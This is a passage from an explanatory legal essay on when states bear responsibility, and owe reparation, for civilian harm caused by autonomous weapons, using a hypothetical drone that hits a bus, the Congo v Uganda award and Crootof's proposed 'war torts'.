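The commander need not be on board. Massingham and colleagues see no great difficulty with remote control, and think a craft that only follows a program written by military personnel is arguably under command too. Australia, New Zealand and Denmark already include preprogrammed or automated craft in their definitions of military aircraft, with no apparent limit on how autonomous these may be. A system that learns from its surroundings is a harder case, and they leave open whether a member of the armed forces supervising the learning would be enough to count as command. But they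 conclude that if a craft becomes so autonomous that no member of the armed forces commands it, it ceases to be a warship or military aircraft.

Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie returned to the question in their 2022 *International Law Studies* article, *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms*. They applied the standard rules for interpreting treaties and found the ordinary meaning, context and purpose of "under the command" inconclusive, then looked at the drafting history and what states have done since. They concluded that a commander need not directly oversee every decision, and that the right question is whether the system is fulfilling the commander's intent.

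This makes loss of status less likely than the 2020 post might suggest, but the test is not easy to apply. The commander in the bus case intended to hit military vehicles, but the drone hit a bus. It makes more sense to ask how the drone performs overall in the conditions where it is flying than to treat one such mistake as the end of command. Otherwise every malfunction would strip a drone of its status as a military aircraft, which cannot be right. Twenty errors in 100 trials would then be evidence that the drone is not under command, but would not clearly settle the question.

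Even if the drone lost its status, the strike would almost certainly remain attributable to the state. This is an inference from the Articles, and Massingham and colleagues do not discuss the point. Attribution under Article 4 depends on whether an organ of the state acted, not on the legal category of its equipment, and the soldiers who launched the drone would still be part of a state organ. The state could be in a worse position, since it would have used a craft with no right to take part in hostilities. With nobody in command, a claimant might struggle to find the person who made a particular decision, but would not need to identify that person to establish attribution if the evidence shows that the armed forces launched the drone.

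## Breach, reparation and enforcement against a state

In the bus case, the order to launch the drone counts as the state's own act, but a claimant would still have to show that the act broke an international obligation. The Articles on State Responsibility do not set a general requirement of fault, so whether the claimant must prove intent, carelessness or neither depends on the obligation. Genocide requires intent, for example, while a state usually meets a duty to take precautions if it took reasonable care. The same strike can therefore breach one obligation but not another.

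### Distinction and honest mistakes

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at military targets. Under Additional Protocol I, civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Some lawyers think this covers only attacks meant to hit civilians. Others point out that the drafters put "wilfully" in the definition of the war crime but not in the basic rule, which suggests that a mistaken attack is still a breach.

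Pacholska uses a hypothetical case to explore the disagreement. A military base near the front line has an automated defence system that can detect armed people as well as missiles. Villagers fleeing an attack at night carry machetes for protection, walk towards the base and ignore its warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they confirm that the group looks hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without separate confirmation.

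Pacholska thinks there is no breach in the first version if no further precaution was feasible, because an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the principle of distinction. She relies partly on the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies to have ruled on state responsibility for conduct in battle. In 2005 it found that Eritrean shelling had caused considerable damage, but it found no evidence that Eritrea intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret the rule as requiring intent. Pacholska calls the support for this position modest, which seems right, since the commission treated indiscriminate attacks as unlawful too. On her view nobody owes the villagers reparation, but this is a result of humanitarian law and would be the same if a sentry had made the original mistake.

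The second version breaches both distinction and the duty to take precautions, because the commander used a system that attacked before everything feasible had been done to verify the target. Pacholska's system, unlike the bus drone, can rewrite its own rules, but her reasoning applies to both. People who decide on an attack must be able to foresee that the weapon will engage only lawful targets.

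The commander in the bus case honestly relied on an error rate of 3 in 100. That mistake may have been reasonable for the commander, but it is harder to call it reasonable for the state, whose own reviewers had recorded a rate of 20 in 100 in dust. Pacholska looks at what the commander did. It is unsettled whether a court would combine the commander's knowledge with the reviewers'. If it did, the claimant could argue that the attack was indiscriminate. The SIPRI study *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) reports the view that recklessness about whether a target is civilian could breach the ban on indiscriminate attacks, even if the basic rule covers only deliberate ones.

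The state might instead blame a malfunction. Pacholska notes that a simple mechanical failure usually counts as force majeure, which excuses a breach, but that a design failure is different. Article 23 of the Articles defines force majeure as an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes compliance materially impossible. A state cannot rely on it if it accepted the risk. A snapped control cable might qualify, but an error that occurred in one trial in five would not, because the state had already seen it.

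### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. A state can kill civilians without breaching these duties, because the duties concern the care it took. One common test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time.

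This is the claimant's best argument in the bus case. It was probably feasible to wait for the dust to settle or have a person confirm each target. The state could reply that the commander had only the figure for clear air, and so had no reason to do either. But the state had the dust figure in its files, and keeping it from the commander was an omission by one of its officials.

It is unclear whether the duty reaches back that far. Bo and colleagues explain that a broad reading relies on Article 57's requirement of "constant care", which applies to military operations in general and so may cover earlier stages such as programming. On a narrower reading, only the decisions surrounding the attack count, and the claimant would have to show that the commander should have asked how the drone performed in dust. Such negligence would not be enough to convict the commander under the Rome Statute,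 but it could be enough to establish a breach by the state.

### Telling an accident from a breach

The bus case is easier than most because there are test results. Bo and colleagues find that identifying a breach is often hard, partly because states have not agreed what the rules require of autonomous weapons. They ask whether a weapon that misidentifies its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate, and whether its performance should be compared with a human's. Humanitarian law has no agreed figure. Even with a 20 per cent error rate, the answer may depend on how many civilians were nearby and what other weapons were available.

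States also disagree about accidents. The United States told the UN expert group on these weapons in 2021 that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL [international humanitarian law] as such". Switzerland had argued in 2017 that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those caused by malfunctions. The Swiss position covers only "unlawful acts" and leaves open when a malfunction is unlawful, which narrows the disagreement.

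Bo and colleagues suggest that engineers could list and classify possible failures during development, although unpredictable systems make this harder. Many people contribute to a single attack, so it may also be unclear who breached a duty and how several small failures combined. The weapon's digital logs could help investigators, if the claimant can obtain them.

### Duties before the weapon is used

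A state can commit a wrongful act before its weapon harms anyone. A party to Additional Protocol I that fails to review a new weapon breaches Article 36 even if the weapon is never used. In the bus case the state did conduct a review, so the claimant would have to challenge its quality. If the reviewers recorded how the drone performed in dust but never considered whether it could lawfully be used in those conditions, the review was arguably inadequate. If they did consider this and imposed a restriction that others ignored, the breach is of an obligation other than Article 36.

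Boutin takes a broader view of these early duties in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, arguing that the duty in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions to respect and ensure respect for humanitarian law requires states to build compliance into military AI from the start. If tests show that a system cannot comply, the state must stop developing it or redesign it to give humans a larger role. A state that buys a system must test it and seek information from the seller, and neither commercial secrecy nor "wilful blindness" excuses a failure to do so.

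If this is right, the state in the bus case could not have defended itself by saying that it bought the drone from a company and never asked about dust. The principle is persuasive, but it will be hard to enforce while there are few agreed standards for testing. Bo and colleagues think the prospects of holding a state responsible for failing to conduct a review will remain limited until states agree on what a review involves.

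### McKenzie on other duties of states

McKenzie has also written about duties that apply to states or their armed forces outside the moment of attack. *Taking care against the computer*, his 2021 article with Massingham on digital infrastructure, examines Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a defending state to protect its civilians from the effects of enemy operations. In their summary, they argue that the most convincing reading of Article 58 covers more than physical attacks, since an enemy can disable a computer system without damaging the hardware.

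They recommend keeping military and civilian networks separate where possible, although the two share many cables and systems. They also suggest "digital markings", the equivalent of a red cross on a hospital roof, so that hostile code could recognise protected systems. These measures would help an autonomous cyber tool avoid civilian targets. But Article 58 imposes a duty on the defender, so it gives no claim against the state that launched the drone. The defender's failure would not excuse the attacker either, because under Article 51 of the protocol one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians.

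Their 2023 article on AUKUS and the ocean is subtitled "the legal dangers of working together" in the University of Queensland's publication list. A claim that a state was complicit in a partner's wrongful act faces an extra obstacle at the International Court of Justice, which will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of an absent state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. In 1995 the court declined to decide Portugal's claim against Australia over East Timor because it would have had to rule on Indonesia's conduct. A claim that Australia had assisted an unlawful American strike could fail for the same reason.

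McKenzie's 2022 article in the Australian Journal of Defence and Strategic Studies is about the challenge that autonomous technologies pose to the Australian Defence Force's compliance with workplace health and safety laws. A technician injured while launching the drone might rely on these laws, but they are national laws, so breaking them is not in itself an internationally wrongful act.

### What the state would owe

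Under Article 31 of the Articles, a responsible state must make full reparation for the injury its wrongful act caused, including moral as well as material damage. Article 34 lists three forms, which can be combined:

- restitution (Article 35) restores the situation that existed before the breach, unless this is impossible or wholly disproportionate;
- compensation (Article 36) pays for financially assessable damage that restitution does not make good;
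- satisfaction (Article 37) covers what remains, for example through an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology.

Restitution cannot help the dead passengers, so the state would mainly owe compensation for the deaths, injuries and destroyed bus, perhaps with an apology. It might also have to guarantee that the breach will not happen again, for example by banning use of the drone in dust. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I separately makes a party that violates the protocol or the Geneva Conventions liable to pay compensation "if the case demands".

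To receive payment, a claimant has to prove the breach and link the damage to it. That link is easier to show when the state failed to verify the target than when it reviewed the weapon poorly. In the case of a poor review, the state could argue that it would have approved the drone even after a better one, and that the commander would still have used it.

### Who can claim

Article 42 allows an injured state to bring a claim. Injured states include those specially affected by the breach of a duty owed to many states, such as the state whose nationals died on the bus. Article 48 gives other states a more limited right when the duty protects a collective interest or is owed to the international community as a whole. They can demand that the conduct stop and seek reparation on behalf of the injured state or the victims. This right matters most in a civil war, where the passengers may be citizens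 of the state that killed them and no foreign state is specially affected.

Zigane argues that the fundamental rules of humanitarian law are owed to all states, so any state could invoke responsibility for AI-enabled violations. Article 54 also leaves room for "lawful measures" against the responsible state. She thinks these could include suspending transfers of autonomous weapons and their components, or restricting access to the digital infrastructure they use. She finds that states are reluctant to take such measures because of military ties, alliances and income from the arms trade.

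Victims usually have no direct claim. Only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice, and courts have generally read Article 91 as creating obligations between states. Victims mostly cannot sue in foreign courts either, since the same court held in 2012 that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity even in cases about Nazi war crimes. They can sue in the courts of the state that attacked them, with mixed results. Germany's highest civil court rejected claims over a 2009 air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan, while a Dutch district court in 2022 found the Netherlands liable for a 2007 bombing in Chora.

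Human rights courts offer another route, but only against states that accept their jurisdiction, and it is difficult to determine whom a state's human rights duties protect when it attacks abroad.

### Congo's claim against Uganda

A state can win reparation at the International Court of Justice, as the Democratic Republic of the Congo did against Uganda. Congo sued in June 1999 over Uganda's military intervention. In December 2005, the court found Uganda responsible for the unlawful use of force and for violations of humanitarian law and human rights, among other breaches. The two states failed to agree on reparation, and the court did not set the amount until 9 February 2022.

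Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. The court awarded $325 million: $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for natural resources. It ordered Uganda to pay in five annual instalments of $65 million, from September 2022 to September 2026. The last instalment fell due 27 years after Congo filed the case.

The award was about 3 per cent of the claim, though half of the claim was for damage to Congo's wider economy, which the court rejected. The court thought the evidence suggested that Uganda owed reparation for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths. Even if the bereaved received the whole $225 million, they would get only $15,000 to $22,500 for each death, and the sum also has to cover injuries, sexual violence, child soldiers and displacement. The money goes to the Congolese government, which undertook to distribute it to the victims.

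The case did not involve autonomous weapons, and a claim about one bus would be much smaller and simpler. The court's treatment of proof is still encouraging. It accepted that detailed proof of each loss was impossible after a long war and awarded global sums instead. In Ituri, the district Uganda had occupied, it also required Uganda to show that its failures as an occupier had not caused particular injuries.

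### The case against relying on states

Congo could sue Uganda because both states had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Congo also filed a case against Rwanda the same day it sued Uganda, but withdrew it. It sued Rwanda again in 2002 and lost in 2006 because the court had no jurisdiction. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) counted only 72 of the 193 UN members as subject to the court's compulsory jurisdiction. China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them.

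Secrecy is a problem even when a court has jurisdiction. In the Bosnian genocide case, Serbia produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, and the court declined to demand the full text. A state accused over the bus could similarly withhold its test results and the drone's logs. Without them, the claimant might know only that something from the air hit the bus, not that the weapon was autonomous, and would have little chance of proving that the state had ignored a known fault.

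A government also has to be willing to bring the claim, and bereaved families cannot force it to. It may decline because it depends on the other state for trade or arms, or because it worries that its own forces' conduct will come under scrutiny.

Finally, a state can pay compensation out of taxes while the official who withheld the dust figure keeps their job, so critics may reasonably doubt that this deters anyone. Pacholska worries instead that tying the state's responsibility to a commander's wrongful conduct would unfairly expose the commander to disciplinary or criminal charges when a tested weapon malfunctions. This is one reason she suggests treating future fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state. But a finding against the state does not itself require the state to punish the commander.

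### Crootof's "war torts"

Crootof, an American legal scholar, proposes a category of "war torts" to address some of these problems. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer must compensate the victim. War torts would be serious violations of humanitarian law for which a state is responsible, whether or not anyone has committed a war crime. For autonomous weapons, Crootof would make states strictly liable, so a victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The state could reduce its liability only by showing that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

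Crootof compares these weapons to dangerous animals and other hazards that remain risky however careful the owner is. Under a negligence rule, a state that takes reasonable care pays nothing, however often it uses the weapon. Strict liability makes it pay for every accident, which gives it a reason to use the weapon less often or only where few civilians are present. She also proposes a specialised tribunal where independent representatives could sue for victims whose governments will not.

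Crootof's main example is Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. She says the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter jet, but the US Navy's investigation found that the system had worked as designed and blamed crew errors. Iran sued, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting fault. Crootof infers that states may be more willing to pay if doing so does not label them as criminals.

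The proposal would make the bus case much simpler, since the passengers' families would not need the missing figure. But strict liability goes beyond existing law, whereas Crootof presents state responsibility for these weapons as mostly a clarification of it. A state currently owes nothing for an honest mistake that breaches no rule, and Boutin says strict liability would require new rules. Crootof's definition also requires a victim to prove a serious violation of humanitarian law, which may still mean proving carelessness.

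The incentives could also backfire, because a state that pays for every civilian its drones kill by mistake, but not for those its pilots kill, has a reason to send pilots even when they make more mistakes. Applying the same rule to all weapons would avoid this, but states would probably resist it even more. Crootof notes that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental damage and brought few of them into force. The tribunal she proposes would also need states' consent, although she thinks they might accept one limited to autonomous weapons.

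### What states have accepted

The UN expert group's 2022 report said that a state is responsible for all its internationally wrongful acts, including any that may involve autonomous weapons. It also said that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with humanitarian law. These statements make it harder for a government to argue that a weapon's autonomy exempts it from the ordinary rules. But the first statement largely repeats Article 1 of the Articles on State Responsibility and does not settle when a malfunction or a mistaken attack is wrongful.

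Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they disagree about whether the rules should be legally binding. The United States has preferred nonbinding measures, and Russia has opposed binding rules.

A binding text could create new duties, such as testing weapons in the conditions where armed forces will use them and giving commanders the results. Breaking such a duty would itself be a wrongful act. A nonbinding text could not create these duties, but a claimant might still cite it as evidence of what precautions are feasible.
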